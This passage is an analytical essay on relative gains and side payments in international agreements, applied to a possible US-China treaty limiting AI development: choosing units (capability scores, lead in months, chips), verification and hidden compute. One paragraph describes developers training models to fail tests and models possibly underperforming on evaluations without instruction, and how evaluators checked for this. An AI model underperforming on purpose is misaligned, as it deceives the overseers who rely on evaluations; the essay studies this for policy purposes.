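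Robert Keohane, the leading institutionalist, agreed with realists that relative gains can matter. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to another realist, John Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) argued that the importance of relative gains varies greatly, depending on the number of major powers, as Snidal had also argued, and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. They also argued that institutions become more useful when states worry about unequal gains, because institutions can give members information about who is gaining what and help to even out the gains over time.

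Better information is a good way to reassure a government that has exaggerated its partner's gains, but it does not help much if it confirms the fear. If the Community was right about state-owned companies, better figures would only have strengthened its objection, and the United States would have had to offer something else in return.

### Paying countries to join

In the trade example at the start, A gains 30 billion dollars a year and B gains 60. If B pays A 15 billion, each ends up with 45. Every billion that B pays closes the gap by two billion, because A gains a billion and B loses one. If both have a k of 4 in Grieco's formula, each needs at least 40 of the 90 billion, so any payment between 10 and 20 billion is acceptable to both.

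Such payments can take forms other than money, as when the 1922 fortification freeze gave Japan security in return for accepting a lower naval ratio. The clearest example of states paying others to join an agreement is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators.

Rich countries had produced most of these chemicals. Developing countries could reasonably object to paying more for substitutes just as they were starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The protocol therefore let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year delay each cut by ten years, but China and India still stayed out.

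In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries would pay the extra costs of switching, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. They set a budget of $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in spending, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions. The world has phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls.

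It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the money, because the protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and substitutes became cheaper. Milner notes a similar doubt about the agreement to clean up the Mediterranean. Peter Haas, who studied it, described side payments there but did not think they were the key to cooperation. In the ozone case, China and India joined soon after the offer, which suggests that the money mattered.

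The design avoided some common problems with side payments. The fund paid for particular conversions, so a government could not easily spend the money on its army. Rich and developing countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran the fund. The protocol also stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised aid, which gave them an excuse not to comply if the donors stopped paying.

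Some producers still cheated. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China tightened enforcement.

European governments have used payments in much the same way. The European Community created a regional development fund in 1975, two years after Britain and Ireland joined, and later added a Cohesion Fund for its poorer members. According to Knowt, subsidies also helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System. All these governments were on friendly terms, so they didn't have to worry that the money would be spent on weapons.

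### Buying Russian weapons uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from Russia's dismantled nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia would dilute it over twenty years into fuel for American power stations. The two governments expected the purchase to cost about $12 billion, or $600,000 per warhead.

The deal suited both countries. Russia could barely pay its nuclear workers in the 1990s, and the United States worried that unpaid staff might sell uranium to other buyers. American power companies needed fuel anyway, so Congress could treat the $12 billion as a purchase rather than aid to a former enemy. For years the Russian uranium supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

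A dispute over how to pay for the natural uranium in the fuel threatened the deal, and Congress provided $325 million in 1998 to help settle it. The last shipment arrived in 2013, with the full 500 tons converted. Russia, by then richer and rebuilding its armed forces, chose not to extend the arrangement.

The purchase permanently removed a great deal of weapons material, but it did not limit how many weapons Russia could have. Russia kept enough uranium and plutonium for thousands more warheads. It was willing to sell material it no longer needed, but it is harder to persuade a government to give up weapons it still wants.

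### The nuclear technology bargain

Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI are modelled on the benefit-sharing bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and every other member promises not to acquire one. In return, Article IV provides for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The five also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the other members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

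The difficulty is that much of the same technology serves both purposes. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. But enriching uranium to 5 percent takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. A country that can make its own reactor fuel is therefore well on the way to making material for a bomb.

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members, including Japan, Germany and South Korea, have had large nuclear power industries without building weapons. Suppliers could threaten to withhold fuel and equipment from a country that broke its promise not to build them.

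India, by contrast, used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make plutonium for its 1974 test. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the aid began before the treaty existed, so this is better evidence about the danger of nuclear aid than about the treaty's bargain. Iraq is a more direct case, since it was a member of the treaty, bought a research reactor from France, and later ran a secret weapons programme.

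The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Part of the reason may be that governments already interested in weapons look for civilian technology first. But aid also trains scientists and builds laboratories, which makes a weapon quicker and cheaper to develop if a government later decides to build one.

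The aid probably helped persuade many countries to sign, but mostly ones with little reason to build a bomb. For West Germany, Japan and South Korea, American protection probably mattered more than reactors. The bargain also lost some of its value in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty.

Sharing electricity, medical isotopes or finished reactor fuel does little to help a weapons programme, but sharing enrichment plants helps a great deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supplies fail, so that they have less reason to build enrichment plants of their own. Some governments still want the plants, and Iran insisted for years that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to enrich uranium.

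### Why side payments should make agreements efficient

Economists have a general argument for side payments, usually named after Ronald Coase. If people can bargain freely and pay each other, they will choose the arrangement that creates the most value and use payments to divide that value. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay apply this argument to states in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*.

In their model, one state proposes a policy and a payment, and the other accepts or refuses. Suppose a polluting state makes an offer to its neighbour downstream. If the polluter cuts x million tonnes of pollution, the neighbour gains v(x) and the polluter loses c(x). The neighbour pays the polluter T, which can be negative if the money should go the other way. Their payoffs are

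Neighbour: v(x) − T

Polluter: T − c(x)

Each extra tonne cut is worth less to the neighbour than the last and costs the polluter more. The best cut is therefore the one at which the value of another tonne equals its cost, or v′(x) = c′(x).

For example, let v(x) = 12x − x² and c(x) = x². The best cut then satisfies 12 − 2x = 2x, so x = 3. The neighbour gains 27 and the polluter loses 9, so together they are 18 better off.

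Without side payments, the polluter offers the smallest cut that the neighbour will accept. That depends on what the neighbour could get with no agreement, for instance by putting pressure on the polluter. Assume that having no agreement would cost the polluter 5. The table compares a weak neighbour, which could get 11 on its own, with a strong one, which could get 20:

| | Weak neighbour | Strong neighbour |
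|---|---|---|
| Cut without side payments | 1 | 2 |
| Joint gain without side payments | 10 | 16 |
| Cut with side payments | 3 | 3 |
| Neighbour pays polluter | 16 | 7 |
| Joint gain with side payments | 18 | 18 |

Without payments, the neighbour's power determines how much pollution the polluter cuts. With payments, the cut is 3 regardless of the neighbour's power, which affects only the size of the payment. The cut also doesn't depend on which state has more control over the proposal.

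Kennard and colleagues conclude that realists are wrong to think that power must shape what states agree to do. The conclusion holds within the model, but a realist may care more about who ends up with the money. The states in the model care only about their own gains, so their k is zero.

A cut of 3 is still best under Grieco's formula if both states have the same k. A gap then lowers one state's U by as much as it raises the other's, so the two values of U still add up to the total gain. But a higher k narrows the range of acceptable payments.

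The model also assumes that states can afford any payment, that they value each extra dollar equally and that each knows what the other would get without a deal. The states must be able to trust each other to keep their promises.

### When payments fail

Suppose the polluter does not know what the neighbour could get without an agreement, and thinks any figure from 0 to 20 is equally likely. A deal could leave both better off in every case. But the polluter does best by demanding 15.5 for a cut of 3, which leaves the neighbour with 11.5. A neighbour that could get more than 11.5 on its own refuses, so the talks fail 42.5 percent of the time.

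If payments were impossible, the polluter would do best by offering a cut of about 1.24, and the talks would fail only a third of the time. The polluter demands more when it can ask for money. Payments still raise the average joint gain over having no deal from about 7 to 10 in this example, because the agreements the states do reach are much better. Kennard and colleagues show more generally that payments often, but not always, make agreement more likely.

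Money can also change the balance of power. Suppose a rich state gains 60 billion dollars' worth of cleaner air from an agreement and pays its rival 20 billion in cash. The rich state comes out 40 billion dollars ahead, but cleaner air doesn't strengthen its military, and its rival can spend the 20 billion on weapons. Paying in equipment or for specific projects reduces the danger but does not remove it, because a government that gets a free factory can spend the money it would have used to build one on something else, including weapons.

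Side payments also require trust if they continue over many years. American cotton subsidies gave US farmers an unfair advantage over Brazilian exporters. To keep these subsidies, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year. It stopped paying in 2013, and the two countries settled the dispute the next year with a final US payment of $300 million. Brazil had some protection when the annual payments stopped because it could still have retaliated against American trade.

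The United States and North Korea had much less reason to trust each other. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The oil often came late and nobody finished the reactors. In 2002 the Americans concluded that North Korea had been secretly working to enrich uranium. Each side could say that the other had broken its promise, and the deal collapsed. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

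Trust is hardest when one side is getting stronger, because a rising state may promise to compensate its rival later but no longer need to once it is strong enough. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that both camps in the relative-gains debate say too little about such commitment problems. The lack of a world government, which realists tend to blame, is constant, so it cannot explain why some agreements last and others do not.

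Kennard and colleagues add a shift in power to their model and let the rising state pay in advance, up to a limit. If the shift is small, the states bargain as before. A moderate shift calls for a larger payment, but they still choose the best policy. If the shift is larger, the rising state cannot pay enough, so it has to accept a worse policy to keep the peace. If it is larger still, war is certain.

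Some prizes are also worth much less if states divide them. Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, calls this increasing returns, meaning that each extra share is worth more than the last. If a share s is worth s² to a state, half of the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole, so both states would rather toss a coin for all of it than split it. For example, small islands are easier to govern and defend whole, and a blend of two incompatible technical standards may not work at all.

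Side payments can solve the problem in principle. If one state takes the whole prize, worth 1, and pays the other 0.5, both do twice as well as they would by splitting it. But the winner has to keep its promise after it has won, and if the prize is a decisive military advantage, the loser cannot make it pay. The winner would have to pay in advance, and it may be unwilling or unable to hand over half the value of something it doesn't yet have.

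States can sometimes use an agreed lottery instead. Urpelainen argues that international arbitration often works like one, because tribunals tend to produce a clear winner, and public proceedings make it embarrassing for the loser to back out. Eritrea and Yemen used arbitration to settle their dispute over the Hanish Islands in 1998 and 1999. Yemen got the largest islands and Eritrea accepted the result. Both governments could tolerate losing a few barely inhabited islands, but few would take the same chance with their military security.

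## What can be counted when the subject is AI

To reach a pacing agreement, which would slow, cap or pause the development of the most capable AI systems, the United States and China would first have to choose what to count. Two of the main candidates concern compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI.

| Unit | What it captures | How to check it | How to gain strength within the limit |
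|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Total capacity to train, study and run AI | Production records, inspections | Better algorithms or better chips |
| Compute used in a training run | The effort put into building one model | Computer logs, repeat calculations | More work on the model after training, copying from a rival |
| Measured capability | What a model can do on a test | Shared tests | Scoring low on purpose, keeping the best model private |
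| Months of lead | How far one country trails the other | Dates when models reach the same score | Delaying releases |

### Capability scores

The two governments worry about capability, so it would be the natural thing to limit if a test could measure it as reliably as a shipyard measures tonnage. Results from late 2026 suggest that such a test is a long way off.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were about level at the top of that index. When Epoch gave both models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand, Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026)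 ranked Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology.

Astra is therefore ahead, level or well behind, depending on the test. If one of these models had been Chinese, negotiators would have had to agree on a test before they could agree on who was ahead. Benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work partly because benchmarks tend to cover tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train their models to do well on them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

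A model's index score can also change when the model does not. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Epoch index scores for two earlier models, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, give the same models 169 and 166. A treaty that capped scores at 165 would allow Fable 5.1 under Lee's figures but ban it under the newsletter's.

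The test setup matters even more. ARC Prize, which runs a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra had earlier scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a software company, argues that such an adapter may be fair if the product people use works the same way. The standard and adapted scores are therefore both defensible, and a government would presumably quote the lower one for its own model and the higher one for its rival's.

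METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty that held two countries to a 2:1 ratio of time horizons would therefore allow a different real gap in capability at each level. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature.

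The horizons are also imprecise. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times, no larger than the normal spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours might really be 4 hours or 23. Much of this error would cancel out in comparisons between two models, but it would matter a great deal for a fixed ceiling. The growth rate was more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But when METR (2026) changed its task pool in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

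AI models also perform differently on tests than in ordinary use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons, the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both kinds of figure may be accurate, since real work is messier than a test, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on which to use.

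These problems are getting worse as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that capability is becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks take more skilled work to calibrate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours. Tasks that call for judgment have no answer key, so people have to grade them. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

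All these tests also assume that the developer wants a high score, but under a capability ceiling it would want a low one. It could train a model to fail certain tasks, submit a weaker version or ask for an unhelpful setup. A model might even underperform without being told to. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how evaluators checked OpenAI's GPT-5 for this. They used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a list of questions meant to show that the results weren't misleading. But OpenAI was about to sell GPT-5 and had little reason to make it look weak. The same check would be much less reassuring if a government's right to keep a model depended on the result.

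Tests also cannot limit models that the testers never see, and the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR got unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Chinese inspectors would presumably see less than METR did, because they would be working for the government of some of those developers.

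### Months of lead

Newspapers and officials usually describe the gap between the United States and China in months. Analysts calculate it by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Mantell and Stewart give an example from Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind.

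Other estimates are similar but vaguer:

- The China specialist Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more".
- In September, Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported in The New York Times that Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

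Some analysts use percentages instead, which can make the gap sound tiny. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

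These figures may be consistent with the ones in months. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the best American models scored 171 in October, so GLM-5.3's 160 was 6 percent lower. The same two scores can be used to claim either that China is half a year behind or that it has almost caught up. The percentage means very little because the index has no natural zero.

A lead of a given number of months also means a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a twelve-month lead did before. An agreement that kept the lead at the same number of months could therefore let the capability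 gap double.

A lead measured in months would also be easy to manipulate. If an American company finished a model in January and released it in July, outsiders would underestimate the American lead by up to six months.

### Why chips are easier to count

The hardware used for AI can be measured without judging how clever a model is. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced chipmaking machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Large data centres also need a lot of electricity and cooling.

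Epoch has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, in figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. China's share is therefore about 5.5 percent, or as much as 22 percent if all the remaining chips are also China's.

The count does not include a national total for the United States. Most of the large identified owners are American cloud and AI companies, so a rough guess is that the United States has three-quarters of the world's chips. That would be between three and fourteen times as many as China has, a wide range even though chips are supposed to be the easy unit to count.

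Spending points in the same direction. Chan reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. But ownership figures understate the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they also rent computers abroad and some obtain smuggled chips. A treaty would have to specify whether a chip located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and rented by a Chinese one counts as Malaysian, American or Chinese.

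Counting the compute in each training run is harder than counting chips, because it requires finding out what the chips were doing. But a limit on training compute would let a country use any number of chips for ordinary purposes, such as hospital software or chatbots, as long as no single training run exceeded the limit. Existing proposals would set the limit somewhere between 10^24 and 10^27 arithmetic operations per run, a thousandfold range.

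### Equal compute and unequal strength

Write C for the compute a country uses and e for its efficiency, meaning how much it gets from each unit compared with a standard method. Its effective compute is then

E = C × e

Suppose a treaty allows 100 units each to countries A and B, but A's algorithms need only a third as much compute to produce the same model. If B's efficiency is 1, A's is 3:

A: 100 × 3 = 300

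B: 100 × 1 = 100

The treaty sets a ratio of 1:1, but the real ratio of effective compute is 3:1. If the agreement's benefits were divided in proportion to effective compute, B would get 25 percent of them. By Grieco's formula, B would accept that share only if its k were 0.5 or less.

Negotiators could correct for the gap by giving A 50 units and B 150, which would leave both with 150 units of effective compute. A would complain that it was being punished for doing better research. B would not know that A's multiplier was 3 unless A revealed its algorithms, but B could then use those algorithms too, which would reduce the multiplier to 1.

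It isn't obvious which country would play which part. American companies have more compute for experiments, but Chan says Chinese companies have concentrated on efficiency because they are short of chips, for instance by designing models that use only part of their network for each word. An equal ceiling might therefore favor the country more used to working with limited compute.

The multiplier also changes over time. If chips are frozen and efficiency doubles every year, effective compute is eight times higher after three years. AI may speed this up by doing more of the research. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without being held back by a shortage of compute, but still considers it plausible that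 researchers will run short of compute for experiments later. If so, a cap on chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as the training runs, and chips would be a better unit than the example suggests.

Developers can also get around a compute limit through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so benefiting from computing that somebody else did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large distillation campaigns against their models, and Anthropic attributed the campaigns against its own models to several Chinese companies. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Even so, a limit on training compute would count only the developer's own computing, not the computing behind the outputs it trained on.

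Counting chips alone leaves out differences in quality. If A's chips in the example were also twice as fast, the effective ratio would be 6:1. Analysts adjust for this by converting all chips into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. This conversion is itself a counting rule, because chips differ in speed, memory size and how fast they move data. A chip worth half an H100 for training may be worth more than half for running a finished model. Chinese companies also make up for weaker chips by linking hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity.

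### What inspectors could find

Inspectors would have to watch the chips they knew about, track new ones and look for hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could already do the first two, because in the worst case they could shut down a data centre or halt chip production. This judgment is purely technical and doesn't consider whether China and the United States would let each other do it. China's own factories are a particular difficulty because watching TSMC would reveal little about the chips they make, so China would have to let inspectors into its plants. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned 500,000.

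Hidden chips are the hardest part, and the difficulty depends on how many of them are in one place:

| H100-equivalents at a site | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

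Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. This figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government is concealing its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

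Whether a site with 10,000 H100 chips matters depends on how much computation the limit allows. In a large training run, each H100 performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them would pass 10^24 operations in three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^27 in about eight years. Current satellite methods might therefore be good enough to police the loosest proposals, but they are nowhere near adequate for the strictest.

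Better algorithms will make this worse. If a dangerous model takes a site of 160,000 H100-equivalents today and the requirement halves every year, a site of 10,000 would be enough after four years.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run across many sites. A cheat could link several data centres of 5,000 chips each, and inspectors might have no reason to suspect any of them. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods need years of development. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. Engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years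 and fit it to existing chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions about activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and describes six largely independent ways to check them. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. A determined government could probably get around these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. These are closest to being ready, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal engineers.

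Existing methods involve foreigners walking through data centres and questioning staff, the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse. Less intrusive methods still have to be invented.

### Half a million hidden chips

Some cheating is tolerable if the declared stocks are large enough. In Plan A, a scenario for a US-China pacing agreement, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is plausible, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of today's chips are unaccounted for. The project's chips would use around 500 megawatts in total, so it would probably have to divide them among many sites.

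The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden ones are only 0.25 percent of the total. The following table assumes that the United States and China hold equal declared stocks, starting at 100 million each, and then shrinks those stocks. The last column shows how long an honest country would need to match a year of the secret project's computing if it switched all its declared chips to the same work.

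| Ceiling for each country | Hidden chips as a share of the ceiling | Time to match a year of hidden computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.5% | 2 days |
| 10 million | 5% | 18 days |
| 1 million | 50% | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 500% | 5 years |

The hidden chips hardly matter under the highest ceiling, but they give the cheating side one and a half times its rival's compute under a ceiling of 1 million and six times under a ceiling of 100,000.

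The times in the last column are too optimistic, because no one can compress a year of research into two days by adding chips. They are also counted only from when the honest country discovers the project. Until then, its declared chips may be no help. If the agreement bans advanced AI research on declared chips, the honest country will be using them to answer customers' questions while the other country uses its 500,000 hidden chips to do the only such research in the world. In that case, a high ceiling gives the honest country a reserve of chips and a good chance of catching up if it discovers the project in time.

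A ceiling high enough to make cheating harmless would also permit a great deal of AI. Two countries with 100 million H100-equivalents each would have roughly ten times as many chips as Epoch now counts worldwide. Such a ceiling might not slow anyone down for years unless the agreement also restricted what the chips could do.

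## Equal caps, frozen leads and fixed shares in AI proposals

Suppose the United States has 15 million H100-equivalents and China has 1.5 million, a ratio within the range of current estimates. The table shows how several limit rules would affect these holdings and who would gain compared with today.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 15 million | Stays at 15 million | May add 13.5 million | 1:1 if China fills its quota | China, if it can get the chips |
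| Equal ceiling of 1.5 million | Gives up 13.5 million | Stays at 1.5 million | 1:1 | China |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3, at 15 and 9 million | Stays at 15 million | May add 7.5 million | 5:3 if China fills its quota | China, if it can get the chips |
| Freeze | Stays at 15 million | Stays at 1.5 million | 10:1 | Neither |
| Halve both stocks | 7.5 million | 750,000 | 10:1 | China in the gap, neither in the ratio |
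| Split 20 million new chips equally | 25 million | 11.5 million | 2.2:1 | China in the ratio, neither in the gap |
| Same maximum for every training run | Stays at 15 million | Stays at 1.5 million | 10:1 in chips, 1:1 in the largest run | China in the largest run, neither in chips |

The high equal ceiling is worth less to China than it appears, because China would take years to reach it. Huawei and Cambricon together planned to make 1.25 million AI chips in 2026. Even if each chip were as good as an H100, China would need almost 11 years at that rate to add 13.5 million, and American export controls stop it from buying the best foreign chips. Chinese negotiators would probably want access to chips as well as permission to own them.

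The value of a freeze to each side depends on what would happen without it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If the forecast is right, the gap is widening and a freeze would help China. A Chinese official who expects domestic factories to catch up would see it as a loss.

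A cap on each training run, by contrast, doesn't restrict how many chips either country has. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s reach in about three days, the United States could do 1,500 runs of that size at once and China 150. Both could put the same maximum amount of computing into a single model, but the United States could try ten times as many ideas and serve far more users.

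### A low ceiling for everyone

The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the same training limits for every country:

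| Size of training run (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Governments would also have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored facilities. The articles on training and chips don't limit how many chips a country may keep in those facilities.

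The draft's training limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Countries could keep running their existing models but could not train them much further. The draft therefore combines an equal cap on new models with a near-freeze on existing ones.

Scher and colleagues list as one drawback of their agreement that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead". At first, the United States would lose only part of that lead, because it would keep its better models and its larger stock of chips to run them on. It would mainly lose the chance to use those chips to extend its lead.

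Whether an American government would accept that depends on how dangerous it thinks the alternative is. Suppose each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, the agreement removes that danger, and the United States loses 5 points by giving up its lead while China gains 5. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the agreement gains the United States 5 points and China 15. By Grieco's formula, the United States signs only if its k, the weight it gives to the gap between the two gains, is 0.5 or less. If both put the chance at 50 percent, the gains are 45 and 55, and the United States signs with a k of up to 4.5. A large shared danger makes an unequal deal easier to accept, but Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

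The draft gives the United States and China a veto each. They would be the first members of an executive council that can change the rules only by consensus, so if they disagree, the existing limits stay in force. That default is sensible for a limit whose effect stays constant, but better algorithms would loosen this one, because on past trends the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold every year.

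Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban much of the research that produces better algorithms. If some progress happens anyway, the treaty's technical body can lower the limit for thirty days, but after that either country can block the change. Deadlock would then favour whichever country gained more as better algorithms weakened the limit.

### Plan A and the enforced tie

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese restraint delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

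Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors, explains the main terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down about 98.5 percent of existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides can audit. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, add that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. The monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

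Companies could keep training better models below a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, then use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

An equal ceiling on capability alone would not make the countries equal, since the follower might stay well below it. The scenario closes much of that gap by making research public. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, leading companies would have to open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models. A Chinese company could then get as much from each chip as an American one. Alexander says China has a reason to agree because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

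The scenario also applies this idea to economic growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 150 percent a year while the other grows by 100 percent, the first is nine times larger after ten years and could overpower the second. The governments therefore agree to confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor. This is an unusually demanding kind of parity because it would subject a country's ordinary economic growth to inspection by its rival.

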